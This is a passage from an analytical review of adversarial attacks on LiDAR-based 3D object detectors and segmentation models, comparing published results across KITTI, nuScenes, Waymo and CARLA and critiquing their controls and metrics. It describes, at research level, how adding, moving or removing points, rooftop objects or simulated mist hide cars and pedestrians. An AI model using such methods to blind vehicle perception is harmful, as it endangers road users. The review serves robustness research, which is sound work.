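| PointPillars | 85.4 / 36.5 | 10.0 / 23.9 | 25.9 / 17.7 | 8.6 / 26.1 |
| PillarNeSt | 32.2 / 54.8 | 20.2 / 38.9 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 19.4 |
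| CenterPoint | 3.9 / 21.9 | 65.5 / 85.8 | 15.1 / 31.7 | 16.6 / 41.9 |
| FocalFormer3D | 7.8 / 31.8 | 38.9 / 81.5 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 17.5 / 30.1 |

The safety-critical classes lost more in 14 of the 16 combinations. Both exceptions involve PointPillars, which lost far more on cars when the attack added points.

Size may be part of the reason. By the estimate in the first section, the back of a car 20 m from KITTI's sensor returns about 300 points, and a pedestrian at the same distance returns about 115. An attack that removes 50 points takes a sixth of the car's points but almost half of the pedestrian's.

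An older experiment on KITTI shows that size isn't the only factor. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) gives AP for each class as the attack displaces more points. At moderate difficulty, the relative falls were:

| Detector | Points displaced | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 10 | 17% | 22% | 31% |
| PointRCNN | 100 | 48% | 48% | 72% |
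| Point-GNN | 10 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Point-GNN | 100 | 51% | 44% | 75% |

Cyclist detection worsened the most once the attack could displace 100 points, but pedestrian detection held up about as well as car detection. One likely reason is that KITTI sets a stricter IoU threshold for cars, so a slightly misplaced box is more likely to count as a miss for a car than for a pedestrian.

Waymo uses the same IoU thresholds, which may also explain why the pattern reverses there. When the attack moved points, both voxel-based detectors lost at least 88.5 per cent of their AP for cars, but one of them lost only 61.1 per cent for the safety-critical classes.

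### Weak training or a noisy estimate?

Pedestrians and cyclists are also rarer than cars in these datasets. The detector trains on fewer examples of them, so it may be easier to fool on these classes. The test set contains fewer of them too, so the measured success rate is less certain.

There is good evidence that having few training examples of a class lowers a model's clean accuracy on that class. *RareBoost3D* (2025) added synthetic examples of five rare classes to SemanticKITTI, a dataset used to train models that label individual points. Accuracy improved for all five, and adding more examples helped every class except trucks. The experiment involved no attack, so it doesn't show whether the extra examples made the model more robust.

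The measured success rate is noisier when there are fewer test objects. A rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points with 1,000 cars but about 22 points with 20 cyclists. The real margins are wider if the same cyclist appears in many consecutive scans, because those scans aren't independent.

The other source is training itself, which gives a slightly different model each time. *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports five training runs of the same model on a bad-weather dataset. It scores each class by IoU, which here means the points correctly given that class, divided by all points that either the model or the annotators assigned to it:

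| Class | Lowest IoU | Highest IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Person | 61.6 | 69.6 |
| Bicyclist | 39.0 | 48.5 |
| Motorcycle | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| Motorcyclist | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Mean over all 19 classes | 54.6 | 55.7 |

If a study trained one standard model and one "robust" model, the score for motorcyclists could thus rise from 0 to 11 between them by chance. The mean over all classes would hardly change, so it would not reveal the difference.

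Separate experiments can measure the two effects of rarity. Adding rare objects to the training set while keeping the test set fixed shows how much the lack of training examples weakens the detector, provided that the results change by more than they vary between training runs. Adding rare objects to the test set without retraining the detector narrows the margin of error but does not correct the detector's weakness on those objects.

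### Attacks on models that label points

Class imbalance is even more extreme when models label individual points, because most points fall on large surfaces such as roads. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a driving sequence with more than 90 million points, of which rare classes such as people, traffic signs and bicycles make up less than 0.5 per cent.

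In 2023 tests of six segmentation models on 500 SemanticKITTI scans, classes with more points lost less IoU when attacks added or removed points. When attacks moved points instead, the common classes lost the most IoU, especially ground surfaces such as road, pavement and terrain.

The result for removal may come mostly from the scoring method. The tests counted deleted points as errors, and in four of the six models nearly all the remaining points kept their correct labels, so most of their measured loss came from the deleted points themselves. Deleting 100 points removes half of a class with 200 points, but only 0.5 per cent of a class with 20,000. If the per-class scores also counted deleted points as errors, a rare class would look fragile even if the model labelled every remaining point correctly.

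For moved points, the bias is in the opposite direction. The tests measured the drop in IoU in percentage points, so a class that scores 10 without an attack can lose at most 10, while common classes start higher and can lose more. The attack also maximised the error over all points, most of which belong to common classes, so concentrating on pedestrians would have increased that error only a little.

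Newer results don't settle this, because they average over the classes. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali et al., 2026) reports an attack that lowered the mean IoU of the segmentation model LENet on SemanticKITTI from 64.7 to 41.7. Every class has equal weight in this mean, so the same drop could come from moderate losses in every class or from almost completely failing to detect several small classes. These two cases would affect a planner very differently.

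### Near and far objects

Chandorkar and colleagues also grouped objects by distance into ranges of under 20 m, 20 to 35 m, and 35 to 50 m. Far objects were easier to hide for most combinations of attack and detector, but the point-moving and feature-level attacks succeeded about equally often at all distances. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that nearby objects are not inherently safer.

This makes sense for an attack that moves points. If the attack can move every point by a few centimetres, it can move all the points on a car with 1,000 of them, so the extra points don't protect the car. A dense nearby car is better protected than a distant one when an attack can remove only a fixed number of points.

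A flat trend across distance can also mean that the attack is too strong to reveal a difference. The two voxel-based detectors lost about 90 per cent of their AP for cars on Waymo, which leaves little room for results for near and far cars to differ. Repeating the test with smaller movements would show whether a distance effect appears.

The far group has another problem, because the rate covers only objects that the detector found in the clean scan. Hu and Waslander measured how quickly clean detection declines on KITTI. Each distance range below contains a tenth of the validation cars:

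| Distance | Clean AP of PV-RCNN for cars |
|---|---|
| 0–9 m | 85.5 |
| 13–17 m | 92.1 |
| 25–30 m | 82.5 |
| 35–41 m | 59.7 |
| 41–50 m | 40.6 |
| 50–85 m | 13.7 |

The few cars that a detector still finds beyond 50 m are probably unusually well scanned, so the conditional success rate, which counts only those cars, underestimates how easy a typical far car is to hide. The raw rate overestimates the attack's effect at that distance because it also counts the many cars that the detector misses without an attack. A study should report the clean detection rate for each distance range next to the success rate.

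Hu and Waslander chose distance ranges with equal numbers of cars because a range with few objects gives an unreliable score. Their ranges are between 4 and 35 m wide. Fixed ranges like those of Chandorkar and colleagues are easier to compare across datasets, but researchers who use them also need to report the number of objects in each range.

### Do more points make a car harder to hide?

Chandorkar and colleagues found that objects with more points were harder to hide in most of the combinations of attack and detector they tested. They found no relationship for the point-moving attack on either voxel-based detector, or for the point-adding attack on PointPillars. The researchers call the pattern in four other combinations "paradoxical", apparently because the denser objects were easier to hide.

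However, they count an object's points after the attack, which can create a relationship between density and attack success that wasn't there before. Suppose two cars have 50 points each, and an attack adds 100 points to one of them. If that car disappears and the other doesn't, the results show a hidden car with 150 points and a detected one with 50. Denser cars then appear easier to hide, although both cars started with 50 points. One of the four paradoxical combinations is a point-adding attack on CenterPoint with Waymo data. Attacks that remove points have the opposite effect, since the cars that lose the most points end up in the sparsest group. Counting the points in the clean scan would avoid both problems.

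They also compare nuScenes, with its 32-beam sensor, to Waymo, which they describe as 64-beam. They argue that dense point clouds are more vulnerable to small movements because they offer the attack more geometric detail to manipulate. These are the AP losses for cars under the point-moving attack, with the relative drop in confidence in brackets:

| Detector | nuScenes | Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|
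| CenterPoint | 65.5% (41.8%) | 91.0% (25.6%) |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9% (59.2%) | 88.5% (11.5%) |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2% (6.4%) | 18.6% (7.3%) |
| PointPillars | 10.0% (18.7%) | 9.4% (7.4%) |

The two voxel-based detectors did much worse on Waymo, but the two pillar-based detectors did slightly better, so high point density isn't harmful to detectors in general. Even for the voxel-based detectors, much of the gap may come from the scoring rules.

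If Chandorkar and colleagues used each benchmark's usual matching rule, a box 90 cm too far forward on a 4.8 m car passes three of the four nuScenes distance limits but fails on Waymo, because its IoU is only 0.68. The attack is designed to lower both confidence and IoU, so this difference in matching rules could explain why the voxel-based detectors lost more AP but less confidence on Waymo than on nuScenes. They may still have reported many of the cars confidently, but in boxes that no longer fitted well enough.

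The nuScenes input may have been denser than the Waymo input. Chandorkar and colleagues used MMDetection3D, which combines ten nuScenes scans by default. If they kept that default, the input had about 340,000 points, nearly twice as many as a Waymo frame, and a stationary car could have had more points in nuScenes than in Waymo.

Besides having five LiDARs and a single class for all vehicles, Waymo differs in recording up to two returns from each pulse, as Zhang and colleagues note in their comparison of eight detectors. They trained some of the detectors from scratch and used published weights for others, and the mix differed between the two datasets.

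Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OBJVanish*, come closer to isolating density. They had pedestrians carry objects chosen to hide them from the detector, and measured success with 32, 64 and 128 beams. More beams made the attack less successful against all six detectors:

| Detector | 32 beams | 64 beams | 128 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 94.3% | 85.2% | 84.6% |
| IA-SSD | 96.2% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
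| SAFDNet | 90.6% | 88.4% | 86.7% |
| VoxelNeXt | 95.0% | 91.1% | 90.6% |
| HEDNet | 92.5% | 88.3% | 85.3% |
| PDV | 93.0% | 85.7% | 81.6% |

An attack counts as successful here only if the detector reports no box or one with an IoU below 0.1, so small box shifts don't affect the result. The rule also counts pedestrians the detector would have missed without an attack. Pedestrians are harder to detect with 32 beams, so these ordinary failures may account for some of the higher success rate at 32 beams. Running the same test on pedestrians carrying nothing would measure that share.

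For segmentation, density seems to matter less. Gkillas and colleagues attacked LENet on SemanticKITTI, recorded with a 64-beam sensor, and SemanticPOSS, recorded with a 40-beam sensor. Under their strongest attack that limits the change to each value separately, mean IoU fell by 46 per cent on SemanticKITTI and 45 per cent on SemanticPOSS. However, LENet converts each scan into an image, and the images from the two sensors have similar numbers of pixels. When *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) simulated fog, snow and sensor faults instead of attacks, it found larger gaps between segmentation models on SemanticKITTI than on nuScenes.

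### Do detectors memorise typical shapes and densities?

Chandorkar and colleagues argue that detectors memorise the shapes and point densities common in the training data, which works well on clean scans but fails when an attack changes the points. They consider this memorisation the main reason the detectors are vulnerable.

The idea is plausible, and the KITTI scaling experiments support a version of it, since training on a wider range of car sizes helped. But Chandorkar and colleagues didn't vary the training data. Their results show which detectors fail under which attacks, and memorisation is only one possible cause of those failures.

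Their choice of attacks also makes the comparison between detector designs hard to interpret. To be fair to all four detectors, they included at least one attack they expected to be especially effective against each. They expected pillar-based detectors to be weak against added points and voxel-based detectors to be weak against moved points, and the results largely matched.

On KITTI, the order is reversed. When Gkillas and colleagues moved points by up to 10 cm, PointPillars kept only 10.6 per cent of its mAP, while the voxel-based SECOND kept 65.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also found PointPillars among the detectors most vulnerable to moved points. Neither study used the same point-moving attack as Chandorkar and colleagues, so the specific attack probably matters as much as the detector's design. The idea that voxel-based detectors memorise shapes more does not easily explain both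 sets of results.

Two experiments would test the claim more directly. The first is to train one version of a detector on scans with a narrow range of point densities and another on scans with a wide range, then attack both. The second is to attack objects from the training set and new objects matched for class, distance and number of points. If the detector has memorised individual shapes, the attack success rates for the two groups should differ. If it has learned only what a typical car looks like, the rates could be the same, and only the first experiment would show the problem.

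### Only the cars in front

KITTI labels only what the front camera sees, roughly a quarter of the full circle. An attack study that uses these labels can't measure success against a car in the next lane, approaching from behind, or coming from the side at a junction. Hu and Waslander note that the edge of the camera's view also cuts off many cars within 9 m, which may be why clean AP is lower at that range than at 13 to 17 m.

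Many studies narrow the targets further. ATLAS injects cars mostly ahead of the test vehicle, and *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) mainly targets cars 5 to 8 m ahead. Fewer than a tenth of KITTI's validation cars are that close. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 8 m in about 0.6 seconds, so the detector must find a stationary car long before the car is this close. A success rate for such targets is therefore little evidence of whether the vehicle could have stopped in time.

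The direction a target faces also matters. The sensor usually captures the back of a car straight ahead, so the detector has to estimate the car's length, whereas a crossing car's full side is visible. KITTI's image selection favoured a wide range of orientations, but a study that uses only cars in the sensor vehicle's lane loses most of that variety.

In Li and colleagues' tests with pedestrians, the attack succeeded less often when the pedestrian moved across the sensor's view than when they moved along it. The difference was 3.5 to 12.4 percentage points, depending on the detector. At least for this attack, a rate measured only on people walking towards the car would overstate the danger to someone crossing the road.

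Attacks can also change the predicted heading, and whether this counts as success depends on the scoring rule. Chandorkar and colleagues found that heading was especially sensitive to attack on nuScenes, even when the detector still found the object. For a car 4 m long and 1.8 m wide, rotating a box of the correct size and centre by about 19 degrees is enough to bring its IoU below 0.7. The nuScenes matching rule ignores heading, so it still counts this box as a correct detection, even though the error could make a planner predict that the car will drive into the wrong lane.

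nuScenes and Waymo label objects all around the vehicle, so a study can use them to report separate success rates for targets ahead, beside and behind, and for different headings. If a study tests only one of these groups, its success rate applies only to that group, and reweighting can't produce rates for the others.

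## Is the attack adversarial, or is the detector only facing something unfamiliar?

Attacks that put an object on a car's roof usually work partly because the object is adversarial and partly because it is unfamiliar to the detector. When Cheng and colleagues put a plain sphere on the roofs of KITTI cars, PointPillars lost 26 per cent of its 3D AP. An object shaped to fool the detector raised the loss to 44 per cent, so more than half of the attack's measured effect came from having something large on the roof. The proportion varies between detectors, and in one set of simulated scans the sphere harmed detection about as much as the adversarial object did.

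A detector can fail on anything rare in its training data, including cars of unusual size or shape. An optimised attack nearly always produces rare inputs too, so its success rate includes failures that any strange object would have caused. To separate these from the failures that needed optimisation, a study needs a control perturbation, a change of the same kind and size as the attack but not optimised to fool the detector.

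The right control depends on what the attacker optimised. If the attack searches for a shape, the control should be another shape of the same size in the same place, and if it searches for a location, the same object in random locations. Lehner and colleagues ran such a control on their deformed cars and found that most of the attack's success depended on optimisation.

The attack by Gkillas and colleagues moved points by up to 10 cm and left PointPillars with 3.46 per cent of its mAP on simulated scans. They don't report testing detectors with random movements of the same size. Those would probably do much less damage, but without that test we don't know how much less.

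### The 80 per cent figure

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, reported that an adversarial object on a car's roof hid the car with an 80 per cent success rate, while a random object reduced accuracy only slightly. They used KITTI cars with at least ten LiDAR points. A car counted as hidden if the detector had found it before the attack but no longer returned a box with a bird's-eye-view IoU above 0.7. The success rate therefore excludes cars the detector had already missed, but it can include cars that were still detected with a badly fitting box.

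The 80 per cent figure belongs to one version of PIXOR, a detector that divides the scan into voxels and predicts boxes from above. Other detectors did better, especially when the object had been optimised for the standard PIXOR instead of for them:

| Detector | Object optimised for this detector | Object optimised for standard PIXOR |
|---|---|---|
| PIXOR, density version | 80.9% | 66.0% |
| PIXOR, standard version | 77.3% | 77.3% |
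| PointPillars | 57.5% | 8.2% |
| PointRCNN | 32.3% | 20.1% |

The last column is a rough control for PointPillars. An equally odd object, built to the same size limits but for a different detector, hid only 8.2 per cent of the cars. Most of the 57.5 per cent therefore depended on fitting the object to PointPillars.

The control behind the "small drop" is more limited. It seems to have been a single sphere, the shape the optimisation started from, tested on the density version of PIXOR. Tu and colleagues plot the result and say the sphere had little impact, but they do not give a number.

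They also tried ordinary objects on PIXOR, first unmodified and then optimised:

| Object on the roof | Unmodified | Optimised | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 45.3 |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 33.4 |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 32.6 |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 29.1 |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% | 12.8 |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 9.2 |

An unmodified couch hid nearly a quarter of the cars that PIXOR had found, so the choice of control affects how much of the main attack's success looks adversarial. Nearly all of it does when compared with the sphere, but only about 54 of its 77 percentage points do when compared with the couch.

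The optimisation changed the objects' surfaces by no more than 3 cm at any point, but it could also rotate the objects freely and shift them by up to 10 cm. Some of the difference in detection may come from the new position. Testing the unmodified canoe at the same angle as the optimised one would show how much.

### Plain spheres on five detectors

Cheng and colleagues used a better control, because they tested the sphere on all five of their detectors. It had a radius of 0.7 m horizontally and 0.5 m vertically. They compared it with the attack by Tu and colleagues, which they ran again, and with their own newer attack. The table shows the percentage of AP lost on KITTI. The new attack has two main variants, which differ by at most about two points in 3D, and the table uses the same one throughout:

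| Detector | Sphere, 3D | Older attack, 3D | New attack, 3D | New minus sphere, 3D | Sphere, bird's-eye | New minus sphere, bird's-eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26.29 | 36.25 | 43.95 | 17.66 | 7.09 | 16.16 |
| PointRCNN | 15.34 | 22.35 | 35.22 | 19.88 | 10.16 | 13.73 |
| PV-RCNN | 21.50 | 6.99 | 31.98 | 10.48 | 6.53 | 7.46 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.16 | 21.47 | 29.79 | 18.63 | 1.18 | 13.85 |
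| SECOND | 9.62 | 12.66 | 17.45 | 7.83 | 1.31 | 6.46 |

The sphere does much less damage in bird's-eye view, where the height of a box doesn't count, than in 3D. This helps explain why Tu and colleagues, who scored only bird's-eye boxes, saw little effect. The sphere probably makes the detector return many boxes that are too tall or too high, though still in the right place on the road. The extra damage from optimisation is nearly as large in bird's-eye view as in 3D, so it can't come mainly from height errors.

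PV-RCNN lost three times as much AP to the sphere as to the older attack, so in this case the optimisation made the object less harmful than the shape it started from. Without the sphere for comparison, the 6.99 per cent loss to the older attack would have made PV-RCNN look robust to rooftop objects.

The two papers also report different results for the older attack. Tu and colleagues report that it hid 57.5 per cent of cars from PointPillars, but in the rerun PointPillars lost only 12.20 per cent of its bird's-eye AP. The papers used different measures, and Tu and colleagues used detectors that ignore reflection strength, but these differences may not be enough to explain such a large gap.

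The sphere is just as useful for checking whether an attack transfers between detectors. Objects optimised for Voxel R-CNN reduced PointPillars' 3D AP by about 24 per cent, but the sphere reduced it by 26 per cent, so the drop is not evidence that the attack transferred. Objects optimised for PointRCNN reduced it by up to 57 per cent, so those did transfer.

### The sphere in simulation

Cheng and colleagues then took the objects they had optimised on KITTI and placed them on cars in KITTI-CARLA, the simulated dataset. Four of the detectors lost the following percentages of 3D AP:

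| Detector | Sphere | New attack | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 48.28 | 56.31 | 8.03 |
| PV-RCNN | 41.21 | 38.66 | −2.55 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 32.01 | 32.02 | 0.01 |
| SECOND | 46.98 | 46.09 | −0.89 |

The attack looks stronger here than on KITTI, but only PointRCNN did clearly worse against it than against the sphere. For the other three detectors, the benefit of optimisation disappeared. The sphere itself did two to five times as much damage as on KITTI, possibly because the whole scene was unfamiliar to detectors trained on KITTI, so their detections were already easier to disrupt.

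A separate test with PointPillars suggests that scan quality matters too. Cheng and colleagues simulated four driving situations, such as following another car, with and without added sensor noise. Averaged over the four, the sphere lowered mAP by 14 per cent without noise and 45 per cent with it, while the new attack lowered it by 41 per cent without noise and 66 per cent with it. The gap between the two was fairly stable, at 28 points without noise and 21 with it, but the sphere's effect rose from a third of the attack's to two thirds.

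### What the difference measures

The difference between the accuracy lost to the attack and the accuracy lost to the sphere is the effect of optimising the object, beyond the effect of having an object of roughly that size on the roof. This comparison also cancels some errors common to both tests. For example, Cheng and colleagues set the reflection strength of every point to zero. If they measured the clean scores with the recorded values, this change causes part of every loss in their KITTI table, but it doesn't affect the differences between attack and sphere.

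The optimised object could be noticeably larger than the control sphere. The optimisation keeps it inside a box that just encloses the sphere, but the sphere fills only 79 per cent of that box's footprint and 52 per cent of its volume. Cheng and colleagues found no clear link between size and success when they attacked a detector directly, but a larger footprint made objects transfer better in bird's-eye view. A set of random shapes with the same footprint and volume as the optimised object would be a stricter control than one sphere.

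A large difference doesn't prove that the detector's design is at fault, either. Optimisation can search through unfamiliar inputs for the most harmful ones, and these may stop working once the detector has trained on similar inputs. Tu and colleagues tested this by retraining PIXOR with random, unoptimised shapes on car roofs, and then optimising new objects against the retrained detector:

| Training | Best arbitrary shape | Optimised couch | AP on ordinary KITTI cars |
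|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.3% | 68.6% | 74.37 |
| With random rooftop shapes | 14.4% | 12.4% | 74.92 |
| With shapes optimised during training | 10.8% | 5.6% | 73.97 |

Retraining PIXOR with random shapes cut the attack's success by about four fifths without reducing ordinary accuracy. An optimised couch then hid fewer cars than an unmodified couch had before retraining. This is strong evidence that the attack relied mostly on a lack of rooftop objects in the training data, although finding the most harmful shapes required optimisation.

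We can't tell whether the remaining 14 per cent reflects a deeper weakness, because Tu and colleagues don't report how often unmodified objects hid cars from the retrained detector.

Design still affects how well a detector handles a gap in its training data. Tu and colleagues built a version of PIXOR that groups points into pillars, as PointPillars does, and kept the backbone and training routine the same. This version was much more robust to the attack than the original, although both had the same gap in their training data.

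### Ordinary objects in chosen places

Some attacks don't optimise the object. In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues searched for locations above a car where almost any reflective object would hide the car from PIXOR. They represented the objects as random clusters of four points. Using about five locations per car on average, they hid the target in 93 per cent of 200 KITTI frames.

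The fair control here is the same number of clusters at random locations in the same space above the car. A sphere wouldn't work as a control, because the shape is already arbitrary. The attack doesn't need exact locations, since moving each cluster by up to 40 cm hardly changed the success rate. This suggests that the attack exploits broad regions around the car's outline rather than a precise pattern of points. If so, random placement might also succeed fairly often.

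### Is mist an attack?

Zheng, Liu and colleagues, in *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection*, attacked detectors with water mist and smoke, whose shape nobody controls. They recorded both with a 32-beam LiDAR, trained a generative model to imitate the recordings, and added its output to cars in KITTI and nuScenes. Across 12 detectors, 23 of the 24 success rates were above 80 per cent. The exception was smoke against TED, a detector trained on KITTI, at 76 per cent. The rates cover only cars that the detector had found before the mist or smoke was added.

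The researchers chose the mist's position and density but didn't optimise its shape. Mist on both of the car's visible sides hid 87 per cent of cars from TED, compared with 55 to 61 per cent for mist on one side or at a corner. Density had an even larger effect. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024), an extended version of the paper, reports success rates against PV-RCNN for mist on one side of the car, ranging from 13 per cent for the thinnest mist to 56 per cent for the densest.

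Mist also hides part of the car from the sensor. In the recordings, a car that normally returned 757 points returned 274 to 325 behind the mist, a loss of 57 to 64 per cent. This loss may help explain why a detector misses the car, but it probably isn't the full explanation. In the ATLAS tests, deleting 90 per cent of a car's points hid it from the best detector only half the time. The scoring rules differ, but either the simulated mist covered more of the car than the real mist did, or the added mist points themselves confused the detector.

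Zheng and colleagues report no control that would distinguish between these explanations. One such control could be to delete the same number of points from each car without adding any mist. If the detectors still missed most of the cars, the mist would have worked mainly by blocking the view.

They trained PV-RCNN on scans with mist, which could have shown whether the problem was a gap in weather coverage. But they tested the retrained detector only on clean scans, where its AP at moderate difficulty went from 90.02 to 89.99. They conclude that the training improves robustness, but they didn't measure how well the retrained detector finds cars in mist.

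The results are better read as a test of dense spray and smoke than as evidence of an adversarial weakness. Someone could spray a car on purpose, but a lorry on a wet road might produce similar spray.

### Which parts of the car matter?

You et al. optimised the choice of which LiDAR points to disturb, rather than an object or its position. They divided the space around a car into frustums, thin wedges that fan out from the sensor, each one degree wide. They ranked these with a saliency map, a grid laid over the car that shows how much the points in each cell contribute to the detection. They summed the maps from many scenes into one map for all cars.

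Disturbing the highest-ranked frustums first reduced PointPillars' recall on KITTI cars 5 to 8 m away to zero after 30 frustums. Random selection took 50, which is every frustum in the region around the car. Disturbing 60 per cent of the region is therefore enough if the attacker chooses the frustums well.

Two of their other results can be compared directly because both attacks disturbed 20 frustums. Disturbing the 20 highest-ranked frustums hid 88 per cent of the cars, while disturbing a random 20 of the top 30 hid 59 per cent. Careful selection therefore raised the share of cars hidden by about 29 percentage points. Some of this difference may come from how the frustums were spaced, since leaving some out at random exposes strips of the car between the disturbed ones.

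Attacks with random points provide another control. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) describes ORA-Random, which injects random points into the target's box. You et al. compared ORA with a version guided by their map. With 1,200 injected points on KITTI, the guided attack hid 91 per cent of cars, over 37 percentage points more than ORA. The random attack therefore hid up to about 54 per cent, more than half as many as the guided one.

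Using the map to select frustums matters less for distant cars. Five frustums hid 94.5 per cent of cars about 25 m away, but the back of a car at that distance is only about four degrees wide, so the attack could disturb all of it.

### Salient regions or visible regions?

The maps are similar across detectors and datasets, and one detector's map can often be used to attack another. The PointPillars map hid 95 per cent of cars from SECOND, while SECOND's own map hid 88 per cent. A map from KITTI hid 97 per cent of cars in nuScenes, about as many as a map from nuScenes did. You et al. take this as evidence that detectors share vulnerabilities.

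The maps may also be similar because the sensor usually records the same parts of a car. It can record at most two sides at once, which form an L from above, and SECOND's map highlights this shape. PointPillars' map highlights the left corner. KITTI was recorded in Germany, where cars drive on the right, so oncoming cars and cars parked on the right both tend to have their left side facing the sensor. A map could highlight that corner because most of the points are there, regardless of how the detector uses them.

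The ranking adds to this problem, because a frustum's importance depends on all the points inside it. Frustums with many points may rank highly for that reason alone. A simple control would be to rank frustums by number of points, without using a detector. If attacking the top frustums in that ranking hid nearly as many cars, the saliency map would mostly describe the data.

nuScenes offers a second test, since it combines scenes from Boston, where people drive on the right, with scenes from Singapore, where they drive on the left. If the important corner switches sides between the two cities, it reflects the usual viewing angle. The detector must have some influence, because PointPillars and SECOND produced different maps from the same data, but it may be smaller than the attack's success rate suggests.

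### A hidden car is still a hidden car

For safety, an unoptimised object that hides a car is just as dangerous as an optimised one. Tu and colleagues make a similar point, noting that people carry furniture and sports equipment on their car roofs, so these failures can happen without an attacker. If PIXOR stops detecting a quarter of cars when they carry a couch, that is a serious fault whether or not anyone intended it.

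If the detector fails only because an object is unfamiliar, the threat may be worse, because an attacker who can hide a car with a plain ball or a garden hose doesn't need access to the detector, a 3D printer or any knowledge of machine learning.

Claims about optimisation are harder to support, because researchers can't credit their method for failures that a sphere also causes, or say that an attack transfers when a sphere does equally well. Detector rankings can also change depending on whether they use the total loss or only the loss from optimisation. On KITTI, PointPillars lost the most AP to the new attack, but PointRCNN and Voxel R-CNN lost more than PointPillars did to the optimisation itself. The total loss is more relevant to choosing a detector for roads full of loaded cars, while the loss from optimisation is more relevant to studying adversarial robustness.

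The remedy also depends on the cause. If an unoptimised sphere produces most of the attack's effect, adding cars with loaded roofs to the training data is a sensible first step, and doing so did not reduce PIXOR's accuracy on ordinary cars. If only an optimised object works, as with the deformations that Lehner and colleagues tested, more varied data may barely help, and the detector probably has to train on the attack itself.

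## Do results from one dataset hold on another dataset or on a real sensor?

Results often don't hold on another dataset or on a real sensor. The LiDAttack method adds a few points beside an object to make a detector miss or misclassify it. *LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of around 90 per cent on KITTI, nuScenes and the team's own recordings. But when Chandorkar and colleagues ran the attack on nuScenes and Waymo Open, it typically lowered the detectors' average precision by less than 2.6 per cent.

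### One attack, three results

LiDAttack is a black-box attack, so it uses only the detector's output. With ten added points, Chen and colleagues measured these success rates against pedestrians, using the middle of three difficulty grades for KITTI and nuScenes:

| Detector | KITTI | nuScenes | Own recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 92% | 90% | 64% |
| PointPillars | 86% | 95% | 47% |
| PV-RCNN++ | 64% | 74% | 32% |

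The attack's success rates are much lower on Chen and colleagues' own recordings, perhaps partly because those scans are denser. They also report the added points as a percentage of each scan, which implies about 300,000 points per scan in their own data and 35,000 in nuScenes. With 40 added points, the attack reached 90 per cent against PointPillars on their own data too.

PointPillars is the only detector in both studies. Chen and colleagues reported that ten points were enough to fool it on 93 per cent of moderately difficult nuScenes cars, while Chandorkar and colleagues found no change in its AP for nuScenes cars. Neither the dataset nor the detector's basic design can therefore explain the difference between these results.

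The measure of success could explain some of it. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful when the detector's confidence falls below its default threshold, so a drop from 0.31 to 0.29 might be enough. AP covers all thresholds and would hardly change. But Chandorkar and colleagues also measured average confidence, which small drops across most objects would have lowered. On nuScenes it rose slightly for all four detectors, both for cars and for the safety-critical classes.

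Clean misses don't explain much either. Chen and colleagues don't exclude them, but their detectors misidentified only 1 to 13 per cent of objects without an attack.

The choice of targets could account for nearly the whole gap. If a scan contains 35 labelled objects, roughly the nuScenes average, and the attack targets one of them with a 90 per cent success rate, it hides only 2.6 per cent of all objects on average, so AP and average confidence barely change. Chandorkar and colleagues don't state in their main text how many objects they attacked per scan.

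A weaker search would have the same effect. Chen and colleagues ran up to 1,000 rounds with 20 candidates each and found that success fell sharply once the object turned by more than 10 degrees. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that detectors resist the "universal noise pattern" of black-box attacks, but LiDAttack as published searches for a new pattern for each target. If Chandorkar and colleagues reused one pattern on many objects, they tested a much weaker attack.

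The number of merged scans may also matter. Judging by their percentages, Chen and colleagues used single nuScenes scans, while the software that Chandorkar and colleagues used merges ten by default. With that default, a stationary car would have about ten times as many points, so ten extra points would matter less. This can't be the full explanation, because the attack also had little effect on Waymo.

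Gkillas and colleagues tested their version of LiDAttack, which added 20 points per target and queried the detector at most 1,000 times. It lowered SECOND's mAP on KITTI from 70.43 to 52.51, a relative fall of 25 per cent. This is between the other two results, but it comes from a different detector and a shorter search.

The published figures are not enough to separate the effects of target selection, search effort and merged scans. Chen and colleagues have released their code, so the simplest check would be to run it on the PointPillars model that Chandorkar and colleagues trained, then count successes per attacked object.

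### The same attacks on KITTI, Waymo and CARLA

Results agree much better when two groups use similar attacks on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues and Gkillas and colleagues both attacked SECOND and PointPillars on KITTI, and Gkillas and colleagues repeated their tests on scans from CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that each detector kept:

| Attack | Detector | KITTI (Zhang) | KITTI (Gkillas) | CARLA (Gkillas) |
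|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving points by up to 10 cm | SECOND | 70.80 | 65.48 | 73.21 |
| Moving points by up to 10 cm | PointPillars | 7.28 | 10.59 | 3.46 |
| Removing points | SECOND | 67.92 | 67.98 | 85.32 |
| Removing points | PointPillars | 65.14 | 57.40 | 80.02 |
| Adding points | SECOND | 85.50 | 71.73 | 87.72 |
| Adding points | PointPillars | 89.80 | 87.85 | 95.93 |

The two KITTI columns are close, even though Zhang and colleagues removed 2 per cent of the points and Gkillas and colleagues removed 1.5 per cent. The columns differ most for adding points, where Zhang and colleagues added 164 points and Gkillas and colleagues added 300.

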